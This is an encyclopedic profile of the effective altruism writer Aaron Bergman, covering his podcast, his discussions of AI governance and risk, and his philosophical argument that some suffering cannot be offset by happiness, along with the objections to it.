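# Aaron Bergman on suffering, the long-term future, AI risk and effective altruism's priorities

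## Aaron Bergman's writing, podcast and moral outlook

Aaron Bergman is an American writer and podcaster who mainly covers effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good and put them into practice. Since early 2021, Bergman has published essays on a personal site, Aaron's Blog, and on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong, the latter of which focuses on reasoning and artificial intelligence. Bergman started a podcast, Pigeon Hour, in 2023.

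Much of this work concerns cause prioritization, or deciding which problems, such as AI risk, animal welfare or global health, should get additional money or work. Bergman is a longtermist, someone who thinks effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. He is also a hedonic total utilitarian, though an unusual one. Hedonic total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering, whoever feels it. Bergman accepts most of this view but thinks its adherents tend to take suffering too lightly.

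### Career, tools and forum posts

Bergman graduated from Georgetown University in December 2021 with degrees in economics and mathematics and a minor in philosophy. While there, he founded and helped lead the student group Georgetown Effective Altruism. He has interned at the US Department of the Interior, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and Nonlinear, a small EA organisation concerned with AI risk.

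Much of his contribution to EA has been software and data for other people to use. In June 2023 he made a podcast feed of talks from EA Global, the movement's main conference series, and in July he announced the EA Archive, a project to preserve EA writing. In March 2025 he released earec.net, a search engine that finds EA and rationalist writing by meaning instead of matching words. He has since built a self-updating database of the EA Forum's posts and comments, which is about 17 gigabytes.

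He usually attaches a warning to these projects. In October 2023, for instance, he estimated how many fish people kill, since the United Nations figures give only the weight caught or farmed for each country, year and species. He had GPT-4 supply lower and upper bounds for the average weight of an animal in each group with more than 5,000 tonnes harvested since 1961. These groups made up about 99.9% of the total mass. He then used the bounds to convert tonnes into numbers of animals, and called the result "super unreliable".

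The fish data appeared as a quick take, a short, informal post on the EA Forum. Bergman has kept a running thread of them, *Aaron Bergman's Quick takes* (2022), and many of his views on EA exist only there. Some began as speech; in May 2023, for example, he talked through an argument aloud, had an AI program turn the recording into prose, and posted the edited version with the raw output and the transcript. A month later he proposed an "EA Shorterform" page because he found the standards intimidating even in the forum's section for casual posts. Many of the quick takes are therefore best read as first thoughts offered for correction, and Bergman sometimes concedes the point in the replies.

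### Essays on reasoning and writing

The blog essays are more finished. In April 2025 Bergman's LessWrong page listed twenty posts, fourteen of them from between February and August 2021. Readers there vote posts up or down, and "The topic is not the content" had 182 points and "Direct effects matter!" had 104. An essay on where academically strong students go to college had 82, one on the secret of Wikipedia's success had 68, and "On silence" had 48. The three posts about AI had between 8 and 10 points each. This gap is weak evidence of how readers rate his thinking on AI, because two of the three only announced recordings and he had titled the other one "half-baked".

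Bergman (2021), in *Direct effects matter!*, argued that public debate tends to skip the most immediate consequence of whatever is under discussion, a habit he named "first-order effect neglect". People argue about drug decriminalization in terms of health, crime and imprisonment, and rarely mention that drugs are enjoyable. They argue about a basic income in terms of entrepreneurship and work incentives, and rarely mention that money lets the people who receive it buy things they like. Opponents and supporters of a policy both do this, so Bergman did not think ideology could account for it. He offered three explanations and doubted that they were fully separate:

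- Everyone takes the direct effect for granted, so nobody states it, and after long enough it drops out of people's thinking.
- Pointing to an indirect effect makes a speaker look clever, while stating the obvious one can make the same speaker look slow.
- Some benefits carry more prestige than others. A fall in mass imprisonment is a respectable thing to want, and the pleasure of heroin is not, whichever is larger.

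His evidence was thin, because for drugs and basic income he relied on the first list of pros and cons that a Google search returned. Readers on LessWrong mostly recognised the pattern but criticised the concept. One pointed out that a drug has effects more immediate than pleasure, such as molecules entering the bloodstream, and that money helps people only through what they buy with it, so an effect doesn't deserve attention just because it is direct. Another thought that speakers often leave out the direct effect because they judge that later effects outweigh it. A third suggested that people cite indirect effects to show that they are not arguing for their own benefit.

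Bergman granted that there is no unambiguous way to tell direct effects from indirect ones. When a reader cited evidence that drug use had stayed level or fallen after decriminalization, he replied that a fall would count against decriminalization, because people would spend less time enjoying drugs, though he doubted that this loss would outweigh the gain from fewer people in prison. His reply preserves the point in the essay that matters most for his later work, which is that pleasures and pains count however the effect is classified, even when they are undignified to mention.

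### Pigeon Hour

Bergman describes *Pigeon Hour* as recorded conversations and "a minimal viable pod". He prepares and edits little, and most episodes run for more than an hour. The guests are often friends from EA circles on Twitter. Subjects have included housing policy, personal identity, rock climbing, the shortcomings of the American heating and ventilation trade, and s-risk, the risk of astronomical suffering. The participants recorded one episode drunk as a reward to donors for meeting a fundraising target.

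AI comes up often on the podcast. In 2023 episodes, Bergman talked with Holly Elmore about pausing AI development and with Sarah Woodhouse, who first worried that AI would take her job and later wrote about AI safety for a large audience. In the Woodhouse episode, he also defended giving money to improve the lives of farmed shrimp, arguing that the problem is large, that money can make progress on it, and that few others are funding it. These are EA's standard tests for prioritizing causes, and he applies them to both animals and AI.

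The most substantial discussion of AI policy is Bergman's conversation with Nathan Barnard in August 2023. Barnard, who hoped to become an AI governance researcher and had spent about three weeks on the subject full time, had been studying bank stress tests. In a stress test a central bank models a severe downturn and checks whether each large bank would survive it. Barnard drew several lessons for AI:

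- Banks do shift business to wherever the rules are cheapest, yet every major central bank adopted strict stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis, and the US Federal Reserve did not have to force the others. Competition between countries may therefore constrain AI rules less than people fear.
- Banks have mostly failed to game the tests, since central banks keep their models secret and change the scenarios from year to year. Barnard's example of the tests' force was Citibank, whose shares fell 6% in 2014 when it failed one.
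- Industry standards tend to harden into law. Mortgage lenders used stress tests in the 1990s, before regulators did, and in 1975 the US government wrote the ratings of a few private credit agencies into its rules. Barnard thought the same could happen to the tests of ARC Evals, the AI evaluation group that now goes by the name METR.
- Financial laws that followed a crisis have been good, and laws that preceded one have been poor.

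Barnard came away more hopeful about what a strong, expert regulator could do and more frightened of a world in which an AI disaster comes without warning. Barnard looked to compute governance, which means regulating AI through the large amounts of specialised computing that the most advanced models need. It is hard to use that much computing without anyone noticing.

Bergman was more pessimistic, and expected governments to regulate AI "in a stupid way" because there are many ways to write a poor rule and good ones usually come from trial and error. He thought the rules would probably be too lenient. He doubted that a first major AI law from Congress would come anywhere near the best available trade-off between economic growth and safety. He also thought it plausible, with some embarrassment, that a handful of people at the leading AI companies would do a better job than the American political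 process, and he was more optimistic about rules that start within the industry. Barnard replied that AI rules need not be optimal. If the aim is to prevent one very bad outcome, a law is worth having even if it slows growth more than it should.

Bergman said his view rested on broad impressions and that he would mostly defer to the typical EA governance researcher. Barnard objected that people who choose that career already believe governance can work. The history of credit ratings is also a reason to doubt Bergman's confidence in industry rules. Barnard said that regulators adopted the agencies' ratings because that was easier than building their own system, and that those ratings later played a major part in the 2008 crisis.

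A month later Bergman published the audio and transcript of *AI Consciousness Report* (2023), a panel discussion from the NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program. He did not speak in it. The philosopher Jeff Sebo moderated, and four of the nineteen people who had written a long report on AI consciousness presented it. The philosopher Robert Long explained that the team had drawn "indicator properties", which are features of how a system processes information, from several scientific theories of consciousness and then checked AI systems for them. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind has many specialised modules and a shared workspace that takes in the output of one module and broadcasts it back to all of them. Information in the language models of the time ran from the input layer to the output layer without such a loop, so they probably lacked this theory's indicators.

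The team judged that no AI system in 2023 was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Their assessment assumes computational functionalism, the contested thesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Bergman's interest is understandable, because if only felt experience has value, a machine's moral standing depends entirely on whether it has any.

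In episode 12 of *Pigeon Hour*, from April 2024, Bergman discussed his priorities with Arthur Wright, a friend who did not share them and was then finishing a master's degree in economics. Wright said a strict hedonistic utilitarian might well conclude that only AI and animals deserve attention. But he was too unsure of hedonistic utilitarianism to build a career on it, and preferred to spread effort across several moral outlooks. Bergman considered AI's importance close to settled. He thought AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and possibly far more.

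They had a more useful disagreement about how best to help people alive today. Wright defended the programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, such as handing out malaria nets. Bergman suspected that preparing for AI could do more, for instance by campaigning for a worldwide basic income. Wright answered that AI was more likely to make workers productive than to replace them.

Bergman had sketched a version of this argument in June 2023. If AI brings explosive growth, the gains will go to people who own shares, and the world's poorest own none, so donors might do better to invest on their behalf and pay out within 25 years. A commenter replied that if AI is about to transform everyone's prospects, the most valuable thing to give a poor person now is survival until then, which favours spending on malaria nets at once. This is a strong objection to delaying donations, but it doesn't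 apply to the campaign for a basic income.

By 2025 Bergman's estimates had become more pessimistic. That March he recorded himself reading aloud *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. They foresee a rapid series of "grand challenges", including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy and the treatment of digital minds. In about half an hour of commentary, which he called "quarter-baked", Bergman complained that a century of progress in a decade was close to the most cautious reading of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model, and that they should have said so more bluntly.

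He also gave his P(doom), shorthand for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. It was 35% at the time of a government executive order on AI, later rose to around 50%, and was perhaps 60% after the paper. By "doom" he loosely meant that humanity leaves at least one of the grand challenges unsolved. This is much broader than extinction, so his figure is not directly comparable with estimates of extinction risk. He reasoned that many things must all go right. If eight independent challenges each had a 70% chance of going well, the chance of all eight going well would be about 6%. Bergman noted that the challenges are not independent, but did not say how much that should raise the figure.

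The podcast has since moved back towards ethics and giving. In October 2025 Bergman read out his essay on suffering that happiness cannot offset. In January 2026 his friend Robi Rahman, who has worked on AI forecasting at the research group Epoch, argued that a small donor should give everything to one charity, since a gift of $10,000 will not change which charity is best. Bergman half-defended splitting donations, because he shares few ordinary moral intuitions and so suspects this one may have some merit.

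### The July 2023 list of values

In July 2023, Bergman opened a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, to ask where he should donate given his values. When a reader on the EA Forum asked what those values were, he replied with a list that is his most compact statement of his ethics.

Bergman's moral outlook begins with "some flavor of hedonic utilitarianism", in which only the pleasant or unpleasant quality of experience has value in itself. Knowledge, freedom and beauty would then matter only for their effect on how someone feels. He wrote that he was "pretty convinced" of this view, though he endorses moral uncertainty, the practice of allowing for the chance that one's moral theory is wrong. He also wrote that longtermism "as explicitly defined" is true, though he does not necessarily accept the other beliefs that usually come with it.

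He coined the label "suffering focused total utilitarian" for himself and called it annoying. He thinks that many people who describe themselves as total utilitarians, perhaps most, give suffering too little weight. He did not much mind whether their mistake was about the facts or about morality. He departed furthest from the standard view in claiming that some suffering is so bad that no amount of wellbeing could make up for it. He has since debated this position on the podcast and set it out at length in the 2025 essay.

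The list also included moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Bergman credited the case for it to the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette. He was less sure of this than of anything else on the list. In November 2023 he told Max Alexander, a regular guest, that he was about 70% confident in some version of realism, while Alexander was about 99% confident that it is false. Bergman's test case was a button that does nothing except create a person in severe pain. He thought it was a fact that the world is better if nobody presses it, separate from the question of what a person ought to do.

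That distinction led him to question the label a month later, after another debate with Alexander. He wrote that statements about which outcome is better can be objectively true, but statements about what someone *should* do never are, so "moral realist" might be the wrong name for his position. He had said in July that realism hardly matters once a person's other ethical beliefs are in place. His claim about suffering still fits his revised view, because it concerns which outcomes are worse and leaves open whether anyone has a duty to act on it.

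## The argument that some suffering cannot be offset by happiness

Bergman believes in a lexical threshold, a severity of suffering beyond which no amount of happiness can compensate. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order. Just as every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow, preventing suffering beyond the threshold comes before any gain in happiness. He therefore rejects offsetability, the claim accepted by most hedonic total utilitarians that enough happiness can in principle make up for any suffering.

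Bergman first argued for this in mid-2022, in his section of *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a critique he wrote for a contest with Konstantin Pilz, Jac Liew, Hasan Asim and an unnamed fifth author. He then posted a lightly edited version of his section on his blog. About a year later, he debated the idea on Pigeon Hour with Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, and said he knew of nobody else who held it. Philosophers already had a name for it, "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism", which Toby Ord used in 2013. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses principles that each look plausible to derive a version of the idea, in which there is some depth of lifetime suffering that no amount of wellbeing in other people can counterbalance. Mogensen does not ask anyone to accept this conclusion, and explores ways to resist it.

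Bergman makes his fullest case in an October 2025 essay, which argues that utilitarian premises do not entail that enough happiness can offset every instance of suffering, and that some suffering cannot be offset by any amount of happiness. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second.

### What the premises of utilitarianism entail

Bergman reduces total utilitarianism to five premises, which he calls the Utilitarian Core:

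- Consequentialism: whether an act is right depends on its consequences.
- Hedonic welfarism: only the pleasure and suffering of sentient beings matter in themselves.
- Impartiality: wellbeing matters equally, whoever has it.
- Aggregation: the value of a state of affairs is the sum of the wellbeing in it.
- Maximization: the best world is the one with the greatest total.

These premises require a utilitarian to add up welfare but do not specify what kind of quantity it is. People usually assume that it behaves like the real numbers, an assumption Bergman calls the representation premise. Suppose a nice day at the beach is worth 15 and a week of torture is worth −2 billion. Then 133,333,334 beach days outweigh the torture. Changing the figures would change only the number of days, because a positive number added to itself often enough will exceed any other number. Mathematicians call this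 the Archimedean property. Offsetability depends on this property, which is not among the five premises.

To show that the premises can hold without it, Bergman describes each world by a pair of whole numbers, (S, H). S counts units of catastrophic suffering and cannot be negative, while H measures everything else. Worlds combine by adding each number separately, so (1, 40) and (0, 60) make (1, 100). The world with the lower S is better, and H decides only when the two worlds have the same S. This gives rankings such as these:

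- (0, 5) is better than (0, 3), so extra happiness still counts.
- (0, 3) is better than (1, 1,000,000).
- (1, −500) is better than (2, 1,000,000).

The system treats everyone alike and can add and compare any worlds, yet no increase in H makes up for one more unit of S. Other number systems would also work. The hyperreals, for instance, include infinitely large quantities, so a catastrophe could have an infinite negative value that no finite pleasure cancels.

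The counterexample works if "sum" can mean any way of combining welfare that treats people alike and rises with each person's welfare, which is how Bergman defines it in a footnote. A utilitarian who meant ordinary addition will reply that the representation premise was already part of aggregation. One commenter thought that "utilitarian" means being willing to offset any bad with enough good. This is mostly a dispute about a label, and Bergman's point still holds, because anyone who assumes ordinary addition needs a reason to think that pleasure and pain work that way. He doubts that ordinary arithmetic applies to intensity, but he accepts it for numbers of people and, tentatively, for duration. Fifty people enjoying a massage, for example, is 25% better than forty doing so.

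### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, once answered Bergman with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under the theorem, if someone's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, real numbers can represent the value of every outcome so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected value. Bergman replied that the theorem yields only an ordering of outcomes. In the 2025 essay he calls that reply "totally incorrect", because the numbers also represent how much better one outcome is than another.

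He now answers that his view fails one of the conditions. He accepts that preferences should be complete and transitive, and that adding the same chance of some third outcome to two options should not change their ranking, but he rejects continuity. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability *p*, strictly between 0 and 1, at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

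Let A be (0, 100), B be (0, 0) and C be (1, 0). With *p* at 0.999999, the average outcome of the gamble is (0.000001, 99.9999), which ranks below (0, 0) because its first number is above zero. The same is true for every *p* below 1. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as B, so the theorem does not apply. The commenter Thomas Kwa noted that Bergman had not stated continuity in its textbook form, and Bergman agreed. The pairs violate the textbook form too.

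Rejecting continuity is not in itself irrational. The rankings of someone who rejects it remain complete and transitive, so nobody can lead them through a series of trades that leaves them worse off by their own standards. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner weakened the condition and obtained utilities with several ranked components, much like Bergman's pairs. Rejecting continuity does mean that any chance of catastrophic suffering, however small, takes priority over everything else, which Bergman accepts.

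### The Idealized Hedonic Egoist

A consistent number system shows only that some suffering could be impossible to offset with happiness. To argue that some actually is, Bergman imagines an Idealized Hedonic Egoist, who makes no logical errors, knows exactly what every experience feels like, and cares only about their own pleasure and suffering. This egoist will live through every life in the world they choose, so the world that is best for them is also the one a utilitarian would call morally best.

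Bergman imagines the egoist being offered 70 years of the worst conceivable torture, followed by any amount of bliss, lasting if necessary until the heat death of the universe. He would refuse, and thinks he would still refuse if he were ideally rational. He also imagines that if he had accepted and were asked afterwards whether it was worth it, he would say it was a terrible mistake. He calls this directional evidence, not proof. He would be largely satisfied if a reader agreed with everything else but would honestly take the deal. One commenter said they would take it "in a heartbeat", and Bruce Tsai, a friend who had commented on drafts, also thought the egoist should accept.

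Other readers may want to refuse but suspect that a perfectly rational being would accept. Bergman answers that they must then explain how their biases persist in a set-up designed to remove them. This is easy to explain, because the reader, who still has the biases, is the one predicting the egoist's choice. Tsai suggested one such bias, scope insensitivity, which is the failure of feelings to scale with quantities. If refusing feels equally right whether the bliss lasts 10^10 years or 10^100, we cannot tell from the feeling whether offsetting the torture would take an infinite amount of bliss or just an enormous one.

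Bergman thinks the more serious bias is toward underestimating extreme suffering, because people usually theorize about it from a position of comfort and memory does not preserve what it was like. He therefore gives weight to testimony from people with cluster headaches, which lead some sufferers to think about suicide, and akathisia, an unbearable inner restlessness. Such reports are good evidence that ordinary estimates of extreme pain are too low, but much weaker evidence that no amount of happiness could offset it, because a person in agony has no special knowledge of what a trillion years of bliss would be like.

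Bergman also objects to what offsetability would permit. Every moral theory sometimes allows suffering to prevent worse suffering, but offsetability also recommends creating a being who is boiled alive for a trillion years if enough happy beings are created too. He says that many of his utilitarian friends recoil from this implication. Tsai granted that it is uncomfortable, but said that most versions of utilitarianism have a similar one, and that Bergman therefore has to show that his own view's implications are less troubling.

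The way people treat risk counts against Bergman's view. In 2022, when he framed the offer as a week of torture, he was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Karnofsky had argued that a modest benefit can justify a small enough risk of something arbitrarily horrible. Multiplying both the benefit and the risk implies that a large enough benefit justifies the horrible thing itself. Bergman objected that Karnofsky's main example was a one-in-100-million chance of dying young, which removes something good rather than creating agony. He added that people reason badly about tiny probabilities.

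Filan made a similar case in their debate, pointing out that people go to the beach although there might be a shark. He asked Bergman about gambles that would almost certainly bring great pleasure but might bring terrible suffering. Bergman refused at a 1% chance of the suffering and was roughly evenly split between accepting and refusing at one in a million. He said he trusted his intuitions more when he pictured one victim and 100 trillion beneficiaries. Filan found this strange, because people take gambles all the time and hardly ever decide what happens to so many people. Filan's argument is stronger, because if intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, so are intuitions about 100 trillion people or bliss until the end of the universe.

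### The compensation schedule

Bergman proposes a compensation schedule, a curve that gives the amount of happiness needed to offset each level of suffering. To avoid arguing about units of feeling, he plots physical stand-ins, such as the number of neurons signalling pain and the number signalling reward. The curve rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity at the threshold, rather than jumping there from a modest value. He sets the threshold at 5 in his graphs.

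Bergman gives no formula and leaves the curve's exact shape to science and philosophy. The function x/(5 − x) behaves as he describes, though the example is not his. The table compares it with x², which has no threshold.

| Suffering, x | Happiness needed under x/(5 − x) | Happiness needed under x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4.9 | 49 | 24.01 |
| 4.99 | 499 | 24.90 |
| 4.999 | 4,999 | 24.99 |
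| 5 | no finite amount | 25 |
| 6 | no finite amount | 36 |

Bergman thinks the radical part of his view is the claim that suffering just below the threshold already takes more happy lives to offset than the universe could hold. If the world had room for only 1,000 units of happiness, for example, no suffering above about 4.995 on the illustrative curve could be offset in practice. He argues that for someone who accepts this, it is only a small further step to say that the happiness required can be infinite. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who comments as EJT, countered that a person could act just as Bergman recommends and avoid the theoretical problems of a threshold by holding that one second of a cluster headache takes trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to offset.

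Bergman had also written that once the required compensation grows without bound, some threshold is inevitable. Kwa pointed out that this does not follow. The x² column grows without bound, but every entry in it is finite. Bergman called this a "straightforward error" and promised to change the wording. The correction weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. He had hoped to win over utilitarians who already grant that, for any amount of happiness, some conceivable suffering would need more to offset it, but they can accept a curve like x² and never reach a threshold.

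Tsai asked why anyone should expect the curve to shoot up to infinity. Bergman replied that this seemed the most likely way to connect two judgements: that happiness can make up for a papercut, and that the egoist would refuse the torture. But then the curve depends on the thought experiment and gives it no independent support. Tsai also warned that a physical scale can mislead. Water at 35°C is tolerable for a long time, while water above 40°C quickly becomes intolerable, partly because the nerve endings that detect painful heat start firing at around that temperature. Suffering therefore appears to leap when plotted against temperature, though it might rise smoothly when plotted against the firing of those nerves.

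Bergman is unsure where the threshold lies, but he gives an hour-long cluster headache as an example of suffering that might cross it. He told Filan that happiness probably could not offset the suffering of factory farming but probably could offset that of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though he stressed how little he knew about either experience. He is also unsure whether a nanosecond of extreme agony would cross the threshold. Tsai replied that if duration matters, it would be odd to prevent one hour-long cluster headache rather than a million lasting five minutes each.

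### Small steps across the threshold

The hardest cases for Bergman compare suffering just above the threshold with suffering just below it. Thornley imagined two fires, one hot enough to cause agony that happiness can barely offset, and the other slightly hotter and just beyond compensation. The cooler fire occurs in a world where people's lives are good enough to offset it, and the hotter fire in a world where the population's lives are *n* times as good. On Bergman's view, the world with the cooler fire is better however large *n* is, even if the other world's advantage consists of longer lives for an enormous number of people who would otherwise die young.

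Bergman can answer that the two fires might feel very different, but Thornley's second version of the argument does not depend on their feeling alike. It starts with the world that has the cooler fire, which is good overall. Each step raises the chance of the hotter fire by one in a million and, in return, makes the rest of the population's lives vastly better. If every step is an improvement, then after a million steps the hotter fire is certain and, by transitivity, the world is better than it was at the start. Happiness would then have offset suffering that Bergman says it cannot offset. He has to deny that at least one of these steps is an improvement, as his view of small probabilities already commits him to do.

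Tsai offered a choice between two futures:

- **A:** 70 years of suffering beyond the threshold, then a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives.
- **B:** the same 70 years less one hour, then a trillion humans and a trillion pigs who all live in suffering just below the threshold.

Bergman's view appears to favour B, which removes one hour of torture in exchange for two trillion miserable lives. He cannot easily avoid this conclusion. Suppose that some huge quantity of the milder suffering were worse than the hour of torture. Enough happiness could offset the milder suffering, because it is below the threshold. The same happiness combined with the hour of torture would make a better world still, so it would offset the torture too. Anyone who denies that happiness can offset an hour of torture must therefore hold that the torture is worse than any amount of milder suffering.

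A commenter put a similar argument to Bergman using probabilities. Bergman rejected its premise that enough moderate suffering can be worse than a little intense suffering. He added that if he ever came to think his whole argument was wrong, it would probably be because he had accepted something like that premise. Adelstein later defended an extreme form of it in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), siding with utilitarians who think that enough trivial discomforts add up to something worse than torture.

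One possible response is to let milder suffering add up until it crosses the threshold too. Max Alexander, who had debated ethics with Bergman before, argues in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* that this also fails. If only intensity matters, a mugger who threatens to torture one person could demand that any number of others undergo slightly milder suffering instead, and someone who holds this view would always have to agree. If the total matters, a world's suffering could be just below the threshold, so that one more pain, about as bad as stepping on a Lego brick, would outweigh immense joy for millions of people. Past suffering might count toward the total as well, in which case whether ice cream can make up for a small jab could depend on whether somebody broke a leg 10,000 years ago.

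The two had also argued about this on another podcast, hosted by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a former Pigeon Hour guest. *#13 Aaron Bergman and Max Alexander debate the Very Repugnant Conclusion* was about an implication of standard total utilitarianism, that a world with many lives of terrible suffering can be better than a world of excellent lives if the first world also contains enough lives barely worth living. Alexander thinks Bergman's alternative is worse, because the mugger's victims suffer and nobody gains any happiness in return.

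Bergman calls one part of Alexander's criticism circular. Alexander says that a lexical view can favour the world with more total suffering, but the two disagree about how much suffering, in the sense that matters, each world contains. Bergman's complaint about the wording is reasonable, but the mugging works without a shared measure of total suffering. It requires only the judgement that a billion people in near-torture is worse than one person in torture.

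### Bergman's change of mind

Bergman called cases like Thornley's and Tsai's the best objections to his view and the most likely to change his mind. He first gave Tsai three possible replies. The first was that some system might rule out the torture trade and still rank A above B. The second was that the right answer might be whatever the egoist would choose. The third was that B might be better, because suffering just below the threshold feels categorically different from suffering above it. After more thought, he moved away from the first two.

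The remaining reply depends on what happens near the threshold. A response under Alexander's post, evidently by Bergman, offers a rough analogy. If you start at 1 and subtract 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on, the number keeps falling but never reaches 0.2. Similarly, perhaps someone could keep making extreme suffering slightly less bad without ever reaching suffering that happiness can offset.

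Bergman also told Tsai that removing an arbitrarily small amount of suffering at the threshold changes nothing morally, because the curve tends to infinity there. The mathematics does not support this. On the illustrative curve, reducing suffering from 5 to 4.999 lowers the amount of happiness needed to offset it from infinity to 4,999, and any other reduction, however small, also makes that amount finite. He needs evidence that a tiny physical change near the threshold makes an enormous difference to how the suffering feels. Tsai asked for a positive case for this, and Bergman has mainly said that he suspects it might be true.

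Bergman wrote that if small physical changes produce only small changes in feeling, that "more or less disproves" the claim that some suffering cannot be offset by happiness. He found it hard to believe that an egoist who refuses 70 years of torture must also give up divine bliss for a barely noticeable reduction in suffering, but admitted that this was partly motivated reasoning. In the same comment he said he had "updated nontrivially", though not all the way, towards thinking he was wrong that such suffering exists. This does not affect his argument about the five premises, because the pairs (S, H) are consistent even if S is always zero.

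## Whether the long-term future is good, and what longtermists should aim for

Some of Bergman's doubts about the long-term future do not depend on the claim that happiness cannot offset some suffering. They began with *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which William MacAskill makes the case for longtermism to general readers. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about 1,000 people will live in the future for every person alive today. In chapter 9 of the book, he asks whether we should expect that future to be good. Bergman disputed his answer in the quick take that he talked through in May 2023.

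### The best future, the worst future and the middle

MacAskill compares eutopia, the best possible future, with anti-eutopia, the worst. He thinks anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good, but also much less likely. Good outcomes are easy to explain because people use resources to get what they want, for themselves and sometimes for others. They buy ice cream, for example, because they like it. Few people want suffering for its own sake, so bad outcomes are mostly side effects, like the pain a patient accepts from an operation in order to be cured. MacAskill concludes that eutopia's greater likelihood outweighs anti-eutopia's greater severity, which gives some reason to expect a good future.

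Bergman found this convincing but thought it left out the middle of the distribution, where nobody directs resources towards anything and evolution runs by itself. Evolution produces animals that can feel. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing in a second, while even a successful mating improves them only a little. If pain and pleasure evolved to match these stakes, animals will probably feel more pain than pleasure. MacAskill makes the same evolutionary point elsewhere in the book. In the recording, Bergman said that, if forced to choose, he would prefer no wild animals to wild animals living as they do now.

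In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill was less sure. He said he did not know whether wild animals have good or bad lives, and that the answer depends heavily on which creatures are conscious. The evolutionary argument is also incomplete, because it explains why an animal's worst moments might be intense but not how the animal feels the rest of the time.

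Wild animals would remain if humanity disappeared, so even if their lives are bad on balance, that alone is no reason to doubt that a future with people is good. Bergman's argument therefore also depends on his claim that human expansion tends to spread wild animal suffering rather than replace it. He reasons that an expanding civilization takes with it computing power and the things life depends on, such as concentrated energy, water and DNA.

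One of Bergman's own examples, however, implies that human survival is good for wild animals. In October 2023 he drew attention to the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living mammals and birds. The biologist Kevin Esvelt had estimated that it attacks about a billion animals a year. At that rate, it would attack 10^15 animals over the million or more years the species might last, 100 times as many as the chickens and pigs in another century of factory farming. Governments had cleared the fly from North America, and then Central America down to Panama, by releasing sterile flies for the wild ones to mate with. Bergman thought that anyone who saw a real chance of human extinction or disempowerment within ten years should want to finish eradicating it quickly, because there might be nobody able to do it later.

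His claim is stronger for space, where settlers would have no wild animals to displace and any ecosystem they built would add to the total. But they might not build any, and Bergman does not estimate how likely they are to. The argument supports caution about spreading ecosystems to other planets more than pessimism about the future as a whole.

While drafting a blog post on the chapter, Bergman noticed that MacAskill had presented the comparison as partial, writing "We can make some progress by focusing on just two extreme scenarios". Bergman still thought most readers would conclude that the two extremes settle the matter. This complaint about emphasis is reasonable, but weaker than saying that MacAskill overlooked the problem. A reader replied that recent history justifies some optimism and suggested studying how societies get stuck with mediocre values. Such societies also fall between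 the two extremes, but Bergman's concern is with places that no society is managing.

### Averaging moral theories

How good the future looks also depends on how much weight suffering gets, and people who are unsure which moral theory is right need a way to set that weight. In October 2022 Bergman criticised a method MacAskill had described on the 80,000 Hours podcast. MacAskill imagined someone who gives even odds to classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, and strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering. He said the natural way to combine them gives suffering twice its usual weight.

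If a world contains happiness H and suffering S, the classical theory values it at H − S and the negative theory at −S. The average is:

½(H − S) + ½(−S) = ½H − S

Averaging the two theories' scores ranks worlds in the same order as H − 2S, where H is happiness and S is suffering. A world with 150 units of happiness and 100 of suffering scores 50 on the classical theory and −100 on the negative one, for an average of −25. If its happiness rises to 250, the average becomes 25 and the world counts as good, although its score on the negative theory is still −100.

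Bergman objected that this procedure favors the classical view from the start, because it adds up the two theories' verdicts the way a classical utilitarian adds up pleasures and pains. He imagined a suffering-focused twin of MacAskill who starts from the same even odds and decides to give happiness twice its usual weight. But the twin believes that severe enough suffering outweighs any amount of happiness, so doubling happiness's weight makes no difference.

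The twin is not an exact mirror image, since strict negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight. Averaging also does not always favour the classical theory. A theory that puts infinite weight on severe suffering determines the average even for someone who gives it a 1% chance of being true. But Bergman is right that the factor of two is not neutral, because it assumes that a unit of suffering is equally bad under both theories. If the negative theory treats it as nine times as bad as the classical theory does, the same calculation gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness.

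He preferred to imagine advocates of the two theories bargaining over real outcomes. He expected them to agree to spend some share of a person's resources as if negative utilitarianism were true. He thought the share might be exactly half, but he had not thought about it enough to be sure. A donor with $10,000 might then spend $5,000 on reducing suffering, whereas under the double-weight rule the whole sum could go to creating happiness if that scored higher.

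### Measuring a future against the best one

MacAskill often expresses the value of a future as a percentage of the best one. In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he expected the future to be good but to achieve "something close to zero" relative to the best possible future, which he considered a very narrow target. MacAskill (2025) later argued in *Better Futures* for improving the futures in which humanity survives, as well as preventing extinction.

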